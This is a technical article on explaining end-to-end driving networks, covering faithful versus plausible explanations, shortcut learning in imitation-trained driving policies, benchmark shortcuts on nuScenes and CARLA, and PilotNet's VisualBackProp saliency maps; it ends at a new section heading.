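# Explaining End-to-End Driving Networks: Saliency, Probes, Attention and Language Rationales

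## What end-to-end driving networks are and what explaining one requires

An end-to-end driving network is trained as a whole to map sensor data to driving. Its output is either a control command, such as how sharply to steer, or a trajectory, which is the sequence of positions the network plans for its own vehicle over the next few seconds. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the modular approach, in which engineers build separate programs for perception, localisation, planning and control and then connect them. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, ran on about thirty such modules.

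Modules make faults easy to trace. If the car fails to stop for someone, an engineer can open the list of detected objects, see that the person is missing, and fix the detector. But every handover between modules throws information away. At night, headlights reflecting off a wall can reveal a car that is still out of sight, but a list of object positions has no place for that reflection. An end-to-end network can use it. However, nobody specified what the numbers in the middle of the network should mean, so when the car misbehaves, engineers may have no list of detected objects to check.

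How much there is to inspect inside an end-to-end driving network depends on its design. Tampuu and colleagues call a system end-to-end if a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of its inputs, outputs or number of training stages. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the field has since moved from networks that predict controls directly to networks with much richer outputs.

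### One camera frame through three networks

Suppose a front camera photographs a crossing. The traffic light is red, and a pedestrian has started to walk across.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that would turn this picture into one number. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and maps where each one responded. A fixed first layer normalises the picture. Five convolutional layers follow, and then three fully connected layers reduce the result to 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A left-hand bend with a 50-metre radius comes out as −0.02 and a straight road as zero. The network outputs 1/r rather than r because the turning radius of a car going straight is infinite. DAVE-2 only steers, so the red light can't affect the car's speed.

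A person can inspect the input image, the steering value and the filter maps in between. The early maps keep the layout of the image, so a person can display them and look for the road. The later layers are harder to label. Bojarski and colleagues intended the fully connected layers as a controller, but they concede that there is no clean break between feature extraction and steering. In 2017, NVIDIA called the network PilotNet in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*.

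UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, gives a developer far more to inspect. It is a transformer, a network built around attention, in which each element computes a weighted sum over other elements. The attention weights set how much each one contributes. UniAD merges images from several cameras into a grid of features laid out as if seen from above. One module then tracks vehicles and pedestrians, a second marks lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable road, a third forecasts where each road user will go, and a fourth predicts which grid cells will be occupied. A planner then produces the car's future positions. The pedestrian in the example should therefore appear as a tracked object with a forecast path, and a developer can check whether it does.

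UniAD's planner receives the top-down features directly, along with the outputs of the earlier modules. Hu and colleagues mention a case where the plan stayed reasonable although the tracker had missed objects. This is a useful property, but it means the list of tracked objects is not a complete list of what the plan could have depended on. None of UniAD's named outputs records the colour of a traffic light, so if the car stops for a red light, the colour reached the planner through unlabelled features. The occupancy prediction has a more definite role. After the planner proposes a path, an optimisation step adjusts it by balancing closeness to the proposal against a penalty for passing near occupied cells.

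A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) also writes text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that processes images and then the car's recent motion, writes a rationale, and then generates a trajectory. The rationale is the text the model gives as its reason for a manoeuvre, such as "slow down and stop for the red light". To produce the trajectory, a separate decoder refines random numbers, in ten steps by default, into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values. Equations of motion then convert these pairs into positions a tenth of a second apart.

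The network can use the image directly when it produces an action, even though the rationale comes between them in the sequence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each decoder layer draws on the stored vectors of the whole preceding sequence, including those for the image and the rationale. A red light can therefore influence braking through the rationale, directly through the image vectors, or both. Reading the rationale doesn't show which route mattered.

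### Learning from recorded driving, and scoring the result

All three networks learn mainly by imitation, which means training to reproduce recorded human or expert driving. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The network is given a recorded frame, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the difference between its output and what the driver did. For DAVE-2, this difference was the squared error between the network's steering and the human's. UniAD's training adds labels for objects, maps and future motion. Alpamayo-R1 also learns to imitate written rationales, and is then trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its own outputs.

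A recording shows what the driver did but not why. A network that brakes at the right moment therefore scores the same whether its braking depended on the traffic light, the pedestrian or the brake lights of the car ahead. This is a large part of why explanation methods are needed.

Imitation has another weakness, which Tampuu and colleagues call distribution shift. The recorded driver kept to the middle of the lane, so the training data has no examples of how to get back when the network's own small errors carry the car away from it. To address this, Bojarski and colleagues added pictures from side cameras and artificially shifted pictures, each paired with steering that would bring the car back in two seconds.

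The same problem explains why there are two ways to evaluate a driving network. Open-loop evaluation feeds the network recorded frames and compares its outputs with the recording, so its outputs never affect the next frame. Closed-loop evaluation lets the outputs change what comes next. NVIDIA's simulator for DAVE-2 did this simply, by computing where the network's steering would have put the car and warping the next frame of recorded video to match. AlpaSim, the simulator for Alpamayo-R1, builds a three-dimensional reconstruction of a recorded drive and renders new views from it. The other road users in those tests still follow their recorded paths, so a simulated pedestrian will not react if the car fails to stop. UniAD had undergone only open-loop evaluation when *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) reviewed it.

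For trajectories, the usual open-loop scores are ADE and FDE. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between two trajectories averaged over all their points. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their endpoints. Say the human driver went straight and was 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead of the start after one, two and three seconds. The network's plan has the car 10 metres ahead, then 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, then 27 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left. The gaps are 0, 1 and √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres, so

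ADE = (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2 metres, and FDE = 5 metres.

Another plan might go straight but lag 2 metres behind the recording at every point. Its ADE is also 2 metres, but its FDE is only 2 metres. This car is slightly cautious, whereas the car in the earlier plan has probably left its lane. Some papers instead report minADE, which counts only the closest of several trajectories the network produces. Alpamayo-R1's evaluation uses the best of six, which is generous because a vehicle can follow only one.

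These scores matter for explanations because researchers often use the same distances to measure how far a plan moves when they alter the scene or the network. A shift in ADE shows that the plan changed, but finding out whether the drive would have gone differently requires closed-loop testing.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a car brakes at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road, and its screen reads "stopping for the pedestrian". A passenger who sees the pedestrian and feels the car slow down will accept this explanation. But if the network braked only because of the red light, it would have braked without the pedestrian too, and it would have driven on if the light had been green, even with the pedestrian still on the crossing. The explanation is then plausible, because it fits what the passenger sees, but unfaithful, because the pedestrian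 didn't cause the network to brake.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The distinction applies unchanged to driving, as does the paper's warning that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. Such an explanation could convince a passenger that the car stops for pedestrians when it stopped for some other reason.

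People therefore can't check faithfulness by judging whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with a human-written correct answer doesn't help either, because that answer reflects what the model should have done, and a faithful explanation of a bad decision should look bad.

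Only indirect tests remain, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the ones in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two identically behaving networks differently must be wrong about at least one. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. If the car brakes steadily through two nearly identical frames, its stated reason shouldn't switch from the light to the pedestrian. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently of each other. This assumption underlies the popular test of erasing the supposedly important part and checking whether the output changes.

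The crossing shows how that last assumption can fail. A better network might brake for either the light or the pedestrian, so it would still brake if only one of them were erased. Tested one at a time, neither would seem to matter, and only erasing both would reveal that the braking depended on them. Real traffic often presents more than one good reason to slow down, so a null result from a single edit is weaker evidence than it looks.

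Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict, universal faithfulness is probably unattainable and that it is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input. For example, a method's explanations might be reliable at crossings without traffic lights and unreliable at crossings with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since different indirect tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

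### What is in the network, what the output depends on, and what people take away

Much of the confusion about explaining driving networks comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

A researcher can ask what information is present in the network. If a simple classifier can recover the colour of the traffic light from the network's internal activations, then those activations encode the colour, but the planner may not use it.

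Determining what the output depends on requires an intervention, such as changing the light, an activation or a sentence of the rationale while holding everything else fixed, to see whether the trajectory changes. An explanation's faithfulness depends on whether it correctly identifies what the output depends on.

An explanation can also be judged by what a person understands after seeing it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a direct test, taken from earlier work, in which people see the input and the explanation and predict what the model will do. Measuring only whether explanations help people perform better is riskier. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve,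 even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

### Explanations beside the decision and explanations in its path

A post-hoc explanation is computed alongside or after a decision and has no effect on it. A heat map over DAVE-2's camera image is post-hoc because the car would steer exactly the same way without it. At the other extreme, a designer can make the decision depend on the explanation, for instance by giving the planner a short list of named facts ("light red", "pedestrian ahead") and no other input. An error in the list then changes how the car drives.

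Most current designs fall in between. UniAD's tracked objects and Alpamayo-R1's rationales both feed into the trajectory, but neither is the only input. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, divide explanations into post-hoc and intrinsic, and count attention maps and natural-language explanations as intrinsic. This is a reasonable way to sort methods by where the explanation comes from, but it doesn't measure how much a particular network's decision relied on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

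### Who needs the explanation

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several reasons people want explanations, including to improve their own understanding of how something works, to check someone else's, to assign blame, and to persuade. Of these purposes, plausibility alone is enough only for persuasion.

A developer is looking for faults and needs to know what the output depends on, preferably in enough detail to change the training data or the architecture. Developers can tolerate a fair amount of noise, because a method that occasionally points to the wrong cause wastes only an afternoon if they check the result with an experiment.

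A safety driver sits behind the wheel during testing and takes over when something goes wrong. Atakishiyev and colleagues say a typical takeover takes a few seconds from request to completed manoeuvre, which is too little time to study a heat map. A brief, early and dependable sign that the car has failed to register a hazard would help. A fluent but unfaithful message such as "stopping for the pedestrian" could do harm by leading the driver not to take over.

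After a crash, an investigator needs to know what caused one particular decision. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues connect this need with traceability and liability in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024). Knowing the network's general tendencies is of limited use here. The investigator would want the logged sensor data and the exact version of the network, to replay the moment with the traffic light or the pedestrian removed. They would also have good reason to distrust the car's own written rationale.

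An assessor working for a regulator or certification body has to judge the vehicle before any crash, usually by examining a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A few convincing examples help the assessor very little. The assessor needs to know how often the explanations are faithful, across what range of roads, weather and traffic, and how this was established.

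## Causal confusion and shortcuts in driving policies learned by imitation

Behaviour cloning scores a network only on how closely it matches the expert's recorded actions, so training rewards it for using any cue that predicts them. A pedestrian in the road predicts braking, but so does a speed reading that has just begun to fall. The falling speed is a shortcut because it predicts braking in the recording but is not a reason to brake.

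A shortcut does little harm while the network only predicts recorded actions, because the correlations in the training frames usually hold in the test frames too. It causes problems once the network drives, because its actions then affect its next inputs.

Suppose a car records 10 frames a second while an expert waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then sets off. The expert brakes in the first 199 of the 200 frames and accelerates in the last. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in 199 frames, or 99.5%. A policy that responds to the light but wrongly releases the brake in four frames is right in only 98%, so training favours the copying policy. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own, so the copying policy keeps braking because it was braking a tenth of a second earlier, and it never sets off.

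Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use a scene like this to introduce what they call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the network can infer the previous action from its inputs. Driving meets both conditions, and two successive camera frames are often enough to tell whether the car is braking.

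### More information, worse driving

The wider problem is causal confusion, in which an imitation learner relies on correlates of the expert's actions instead of their causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a lamp comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but A learns to brake when the lamp is on, while B has to learn to brake for pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps out in front of A, the lamp is off because A hasn't braked yet, so A doesn't brake.

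The two cars are a thought experiment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates it with the hazard on the road as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together. The hazard leads the expert to brake, and braking lights the lamp.

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem in terms of interventions. Behaviour cloning learns p(A | X), the probability of each expert action A given the inputs X in the recording. A policy that has to cope with its own mistakes needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of each action if someone set the inputs by hand. In the recording, p(brake | lamp on) is close to one. But if an experimenter switched the lamp on during ordinary driving, the expert would carry on as before, so p(brake | do(lamp on)) is no higher than usual. They prove that, under mild assumptions, getting p(A | do(X)) right requires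 the correct causal graph, which here amounts to a list of the inputs that influence the expert.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added a shortcut to five simulated tasks: MountainCar (in which a car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the network's input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The other version left it out. Both versions used the same architecture and demonstrations.

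Both versions predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the networks had to act, those without the extra information approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. The confounded ones needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded network had the lower validation loss but played worse. Since the planted information was the only difference, this is a convincing ablation, but it doesn't show how often comparable cues appear in real driving data.

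The paper cites an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. Giving a network the car's past positions improved its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance it drove fell from 269 to 145, and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although the collision counts varied widely. This finding is more worrying than the dashboard lamp example because past positions are useful for driving, so a designer would have good reason to include them.

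### Choosing a causal graph by intervention

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts from the premise that you can't tell from the recording which inputs are causes. Each of the n input variables may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. For the lamp and the pedestrian there are four: neither is a cause, only the lamp is, only the pedestrian is, or both are.

A single network learns a policy for every graph. Each graph G is a row of n ones and zeros, and training draws one at random for each example. Multiplying the inputs by G removes the variables marked zero, and the network receives both the masked inputs and G itself:

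π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where π_G is the policy for graph G, f is the network and ⊙ multiplies element by element. After training, setting G to "pedestrian only" gives a policy that can't use the lamp.

The method then selects a graph in one of two ways. In the first, the policy drives for an episode under a sampled graph and collects a total reward. A linear regression estimates how much including each variable helps, later episodes sample graphs with helpful variables more often, and the method finally selects the most probable graph. This would soon rule out a lamp-only policy, because it never starts braking. The second finds the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, asks an expert what to do there, and scores each graph against the answers.

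On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of episodes closed most of the gap to the unconfounded policy, and the chosen graph left out the planted variable. The Atari games were harder because a screen has no ready-made list of variables, so De Haan and colleagues trained a second network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers and used those as the candidates. Choosing by reward then recovered the unconfounded performance on Pong and UpNDown, measured with the same compressed inputs, but asking the expert didn't work on Atari.

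The winning graph is also an unusually trustworthy explanation of the policy, because the policy has no access to the variables the graph excludes. When the researchers replaced those variables with random values in Pong and reconstructed the screen, the ball and paddles stayed in place, but the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable.

The method of de Haan and colleagues depends on having variables that each stand for one thing. When they scrambled MountainCar's variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with test episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A street scene is far harder to separate into such variables than a Pong screen, and the paper leaves realistic driving to future work. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) finds variables to mask by changing a task's starting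 state, without expert queries or rewards. This method also assumes separated variables, and its tests were on a pole-balancing task and a simulated arm.

### The inertia problem and copycat policies

A driving network can learn the same kind of shortcut without a history of frames. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network whose inputs were a single camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. They tested it in closed loop in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and the car often stopped and did not start again. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next frame, so the network had learned to treat zero speed as a cue not to accelerate. They called this the inertia problem, and they found it through closed-loop testing, without using an explanation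 method.

To measure it, they counted the episodes that failed because the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such episodes grew with the amount of training data. They argue that this happens because most extra hours of driving repeat common behaviour, including a lot of waiting, while the variety of situations grows more slowly.

More training data sometimes made driving much worse. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, the network trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its routes, while the one trained on 100 hours completed 55%. Timeouts rose from 4% to 42%. Not every timeout is a case of inertia, however, and in the same town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8% with more data.

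Codevilla and colleagues partly remedied this by making the image-processing layers also predict the car's speed. This pushes the network to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, so it depends less on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, the share of routes completed rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

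The same study compared two networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop when there was no threat. An explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another with the same design and training data.

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether imitation policies copy their own past actions. They trained policies on two successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then tried to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The more a policy copies its past actions, the easier this should be. On every task, the imitator was more predictable than the expert. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Across the tasks, the policies that were more predictable relative to their experts also earned less reward. Some simulated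 runners never left their starting position.

Their remedy trains the policy against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's latent features. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so the features need to exclude only information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. Excluding all information about the previous action would go too far, because some of it helps predict the next one. A further penalty limits the total information in the features. On Hopper, average reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

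The Hopper results also show how misleading the imitation loss can be. The policy trained with the adversary alone had about ten times the plain imitator's error in predicting the expert's actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward. Choosing between them by prediction error on recorded data would have selected the worse policy. The authors report that the method did not yet bring a significant improvement with image inputs, which camera-based driving requires.

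### Ego status on nuScenes

Researchers often score driving networks on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The usual measure is the L2 error, the straight-line distance in metres between planned and recorded positions, averaged much as ADE is. In 2023 two groups found that a planner could score well on this measure without any camera or lidar data.

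In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that takes 21 numbers as input and uses no camera or lidar data. Twelve of the numbers describe the car's last four positions and headings, six give its velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a full camera-based planner that also received the car's motion.

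With only past positions and headings as input, the network had an error of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The last improvement is somewhat suspect, because the evaluation sets the command to "left" or "right" when the human driver's car ends up more than two metres to that side within the next three seconds. This gives the network a hint about the answer, although other planners receive the same hint. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and present the result as a criticism of the benchmark.

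Li, Yu and colleagues (*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, 2023) also objected to the past positions, since they come from a human driver and might leak information about the correct path. They removed them and kept only the command and the ego status (the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle), and the error was still just 0.35 metres. Even a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than VAD (1.25) and UniAD (1.03) without ego status. This is mostly because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes.

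A planner without cameras can score well, which shows that the benchmark permits a shortcut. Li and colleagues altered VAD's inputs to test whether a planner with cameras uses that shortcut.

| Change to VAD's input | Object-detection score | Average L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| All camera images blank | 0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed reading halved | 45.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
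| Speed reading set to zero | 45.5 | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

The large errors in the last two rows are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the blank-image results, because any sensible planner uses the car's speed and a false speed should produce a wrong plan. With blank images, VAD lost every detected object, yet its plans moved only 9 centimetres further from the recording on average. That average covers mostly straight driving and can hide rare cases in which the images mattered. The collision rate three seconds ahead also nearly doubled, from 0.67% to 1.21%. The test shows that speed was usually enough to match the recording, but it doesn't show that VAD never used its cameras.

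Li and colleagues found more direct signs that averages were hiding the value of perception. When they trained a simple planner of their own to recognise the road map as well, its average L2 error worsened from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its collision rate during turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. They also introduced a score for how often planned paths cross the edge of the road, and the planner that used only ego status did worse on it than both VAD and UniAD.

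Both groups found the ego-status shortcut by ablation, removing or altering inputs and rescoring the plans. A saliency map restricted to the camera image couldn't have revealed it, because the speed reading isn't part of the image. The tests were open-loop, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) advises treating such scores as auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality.

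### The target-point shortcut in CARLA

Closed-loop testing exposes cars that never set off, but a shortcut can also raise closed-loop scores. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) begins with the observation that the leading CARLA networks stayed on course over routes of about 1.5 kilometres. This was surprising because they had learned from fixed recordings, without the shifted camera views that teach a car to return to its lane, so small steering errors should have built up.

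All these networks received target points, which mark the route with map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger and colleagues retrained one of the networks, TransFuser, with plain commands such as "turn right" instead. The share of the route it completed fell from 84% to 56%, and serious departures from the route rose from none to 0.86 per kilometre. This ablation suggested that the network had been using the target points as a shortcut. To see how the shortcut worked, they forced cars out of their lanes in closed-loop simulation and found that the planned paths pointed towards the nearest target point.

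Steering at the next point brings the car back to the middle of the lane when the point is close, but makes it cut the corner and enter the opposing lane when the point lies beyond a bend. In one such case, TransFuser predicted a quite accurate map of the road but planned a path that cut across it. The network had the information needed to follow the road but didn't use it properly in planning.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected a step called global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole scene and so discards where things are. Replacing it with a transformer decoder, which preserves positions, raised route completion from 84% to 93% and reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views to the training data reduced these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre. In example scenes, the network with the new decoder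 follows bends that the old one cut. The improved network still receives target points, though, and a real map may not place them as precisely as CARLA does.

### Larger datasets, closed-loop training and reinforcement learning

Results on dataset size are mixed. In 2019, training on more driving data made the inertia problem worse. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues enlarged their training set from 185,000 to 555,000 frames, and the overall driving score rose from 54 to 60, but they didn't test whether the network had become less dependent on target points. Extra data plausibly helps when it includes situations in which the shortcut and the real reason for an action would lead to different actions. More examples of ordinary stops at red lights mostly reinforce the correlation between being stationary and staying stationary.

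Training on the consequences of the policy's own actions addresses the problem more directly. In DAgger, an established method, the learner acts and an expert then supplies the correct actions for the situations it reached. In the robot tests by Wen and colleagues, DAgger with 1,000 queries brought a simulated walker to a reward of 2,170, compared with 592 for plain imitation and 2,428 for the expert. The method depends on an expert who can supply those actions, which is difficult when a crash is imminent.

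Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward instead of the expert's actions. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists one such system, RAD, among the remedies for causal confusion in driving. RAD trains a policy in closed loop inside three-dimensional scene reconstructions, with rewards intended to make it respond to real causes. If the reward counts progress, a car that waits forever at a green light will score badly and training will correct it. But a reward penalises only the shortcuts that fail in the training environment. In a simulator whose target points are always accurate, following them is mostly a good policy, so training there does little to teach the network to handle a bad map.

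Other remedies change what the network can use. ChauffeurNet, a driving network from 2018, randomly hides the car's past motion during training so the planner can't always rely on it. This kind of dropout did poorly when Wen and colleagues applied it to their robot tasks, perhaps because the previous action was spread across many inputs. More recent proposals include *GABRIL* (2025), which uses human gaze to guide training, and *CausalVAD* (2026), which tries to remove confounding through causal intervention.

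*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving. It also raises the possibility that vision-language models have introduced a new kind of shortcut learning. Their better closed-loop scores might come from causal reasoning about the scene or from shortcuts in the language, and standard driving metrics don't distinguish between the two.

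## Saliency maps from PilotNet onward

VAD could match most nuScenes recordings even with its cameras blanked, but engineers can't tell from an average over many drives what mattered in a particular frame. They often use saliency maps for that. A saliency map marks the input pixels that a method scores as important for the output, usually as a heat map laid over the camera image.

An early use of saliency maps in driving was for PilotNet, the NVIDIA network that began as DAVE-2. Its convolutional layers feed fully connected layers that output the steering value 1/r. NVIDIA's engineers wanted to watch the map while the car drove, so it had to be fast. Their method, *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016), took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an established method that passes the output score back through the network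 layer by layer.

PilotNet later grew into a larger network that outputs trajectories. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the best version steered for about 500 km on highways between human takeovers. The monitor in the test car still showed the saliency map, in bright green.

### How VisualBackProp builds a map

The deepest feature maps in a convolutional network should contain the least irrelevant information, but they are coarse. The shallow ones are sharp but respond to all sorts of things. VisualBackProp multiplies them together to get a map that is both selective and sharp:

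1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest average to the size of the layer below it, meaning the next one towards the image. This step uses deconvolution, which spreads each value over the patch it came from, with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, point by point, by the average map of the layer below.
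4. Enlarge the result and multiply again, layer by layer, until the map is the size of the input image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a toy network's deepest layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first has rows (0, 4) and (0, 2), and the second has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Their average has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). If the filters are two cells wide and move two cells at a time, enlarging this average copies each number into a 2 × 2 block. To keep the example short, the layer below is already the size of the image.

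| Row | Deep average, enlarged | Shallow average | Product | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 6 | 0, 0.33, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |

The right-hand column could be a lane line. The shallow layer responds just as strongly to something at the lower left, perhaps a shadow, but the deep layer doesn't respond there, so multiplying by zero removes it.

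This calculation does not use the steering value. Suppose the fully connected part of the toy network multiplies the top-right number of the first deep map, 4, by 0.01. The output is 1/r = 0.04, a right-hand bend. If that weight were −0.01, the car would turn left just as sharply, but the saliency map would be the same. If the steering instead depended only on the top-left number of the second deep map, so that 1/r = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, the saliency map would still be brightest at the upper right, even though nothing there would affect the steering.

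*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) raises the same objection. Because VisualBackProp leaves out the fully connected layers, it is hard to claim that the highlighted region is the one that contributes to the output.

The method does come with a mathematical justification. Bojarski and colleagues prove that the map's value for a pixel X is

φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_{e∈P} a_e

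Here γ(X) is the pixel's own value, P runs over every path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, the a_e are the activations along the path, and c is a constant. Their definition of the pixel's actual contribution is

φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ_P Π_{e∈P} [a_e / (a_e + b_e)] · w_e

where w_e and b_e are the weights and biases along the path. The two formulas differ by exactly the factors that determine whether a connection amplifies or suppresses a signal. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small when the filters are small, and leave a closer study of the relationship to future work. Even the second formula stops at the last convolutional layer, so it measures a pixel's contribution to the feature maps and not to the steering.

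The learned filters determine the activations, so the map isn't arbitrary. On a public set of recorded drives, the maps gradually settled on lane markings during training. When the left lane marking vanished between two frames, the highlight moved to the right one. In one sharp turn, the network's steering-wheel angle was off by about 21 degrees, and the map showed the network responding to a poor cue. These observations are useful for debugging, but they rest on people looking at examples and on the maps' resemblance to LRP's. In *Deep Steering*, Chi and Mu (2017) also judged a variant of the method by looking at example pictures. The variant highlighted lane markings, nearby cars and the silhouette of a valley.

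### Shifting the salient pixels

The main test of whether the highlighted pixels control the steering comes from Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. They divided each of 200 road images into a salient part, which contained every pixel whose map value exceeded a threshold and a 30-pixel margin around them, and a background, which contained everything else. They shifted only the salient part sideways, then only the background, then the whole image, and recorded the change in 1/r each time.

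Shifting the salient part changed the steering in proportion to the shift and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The paper plots the median response but doesn't give a number for how much smaller the effect was.

This experiment intervenes on the image, so it is better evidence than a convincing picture. It shows that, in a typical image, the position of the salient part affected PilotNet's steering far more than the position of the background. But it can't confirm that VisualBackProp found the right objects, partly because the 30-pixel margin is so wide. Early versions of PilotNet received images only 65 pixels high. If the researchers added the margin at that resolution, a single salient pixel would have grown into a patch up to 61 pixels high, almost the height of the picture. A useful control would have been a region of the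 same size chosen by another rule, such as a simple edge detector. Edge detectors also mark lane lines and the outlines of parked cars, so with a margin that wide, an edge map might have passed the same test.

The shift test also moved the whole salient part of the image at once. If that part contained a lane line, a parked car and some bushes, the steering response could have come from the lane line alone. Bojarski and colleagues point out that their map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, of a kind probably absent from the training data. The shift test is no evidence that this vehicle influenced the steering.

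Sideways shifts are also a special case for PilotNet, because training on shifted images taught it to respond to them. Its response to shifts therefore doesn't show how it would respond if an object were missing.

### The network that steered by image distortions

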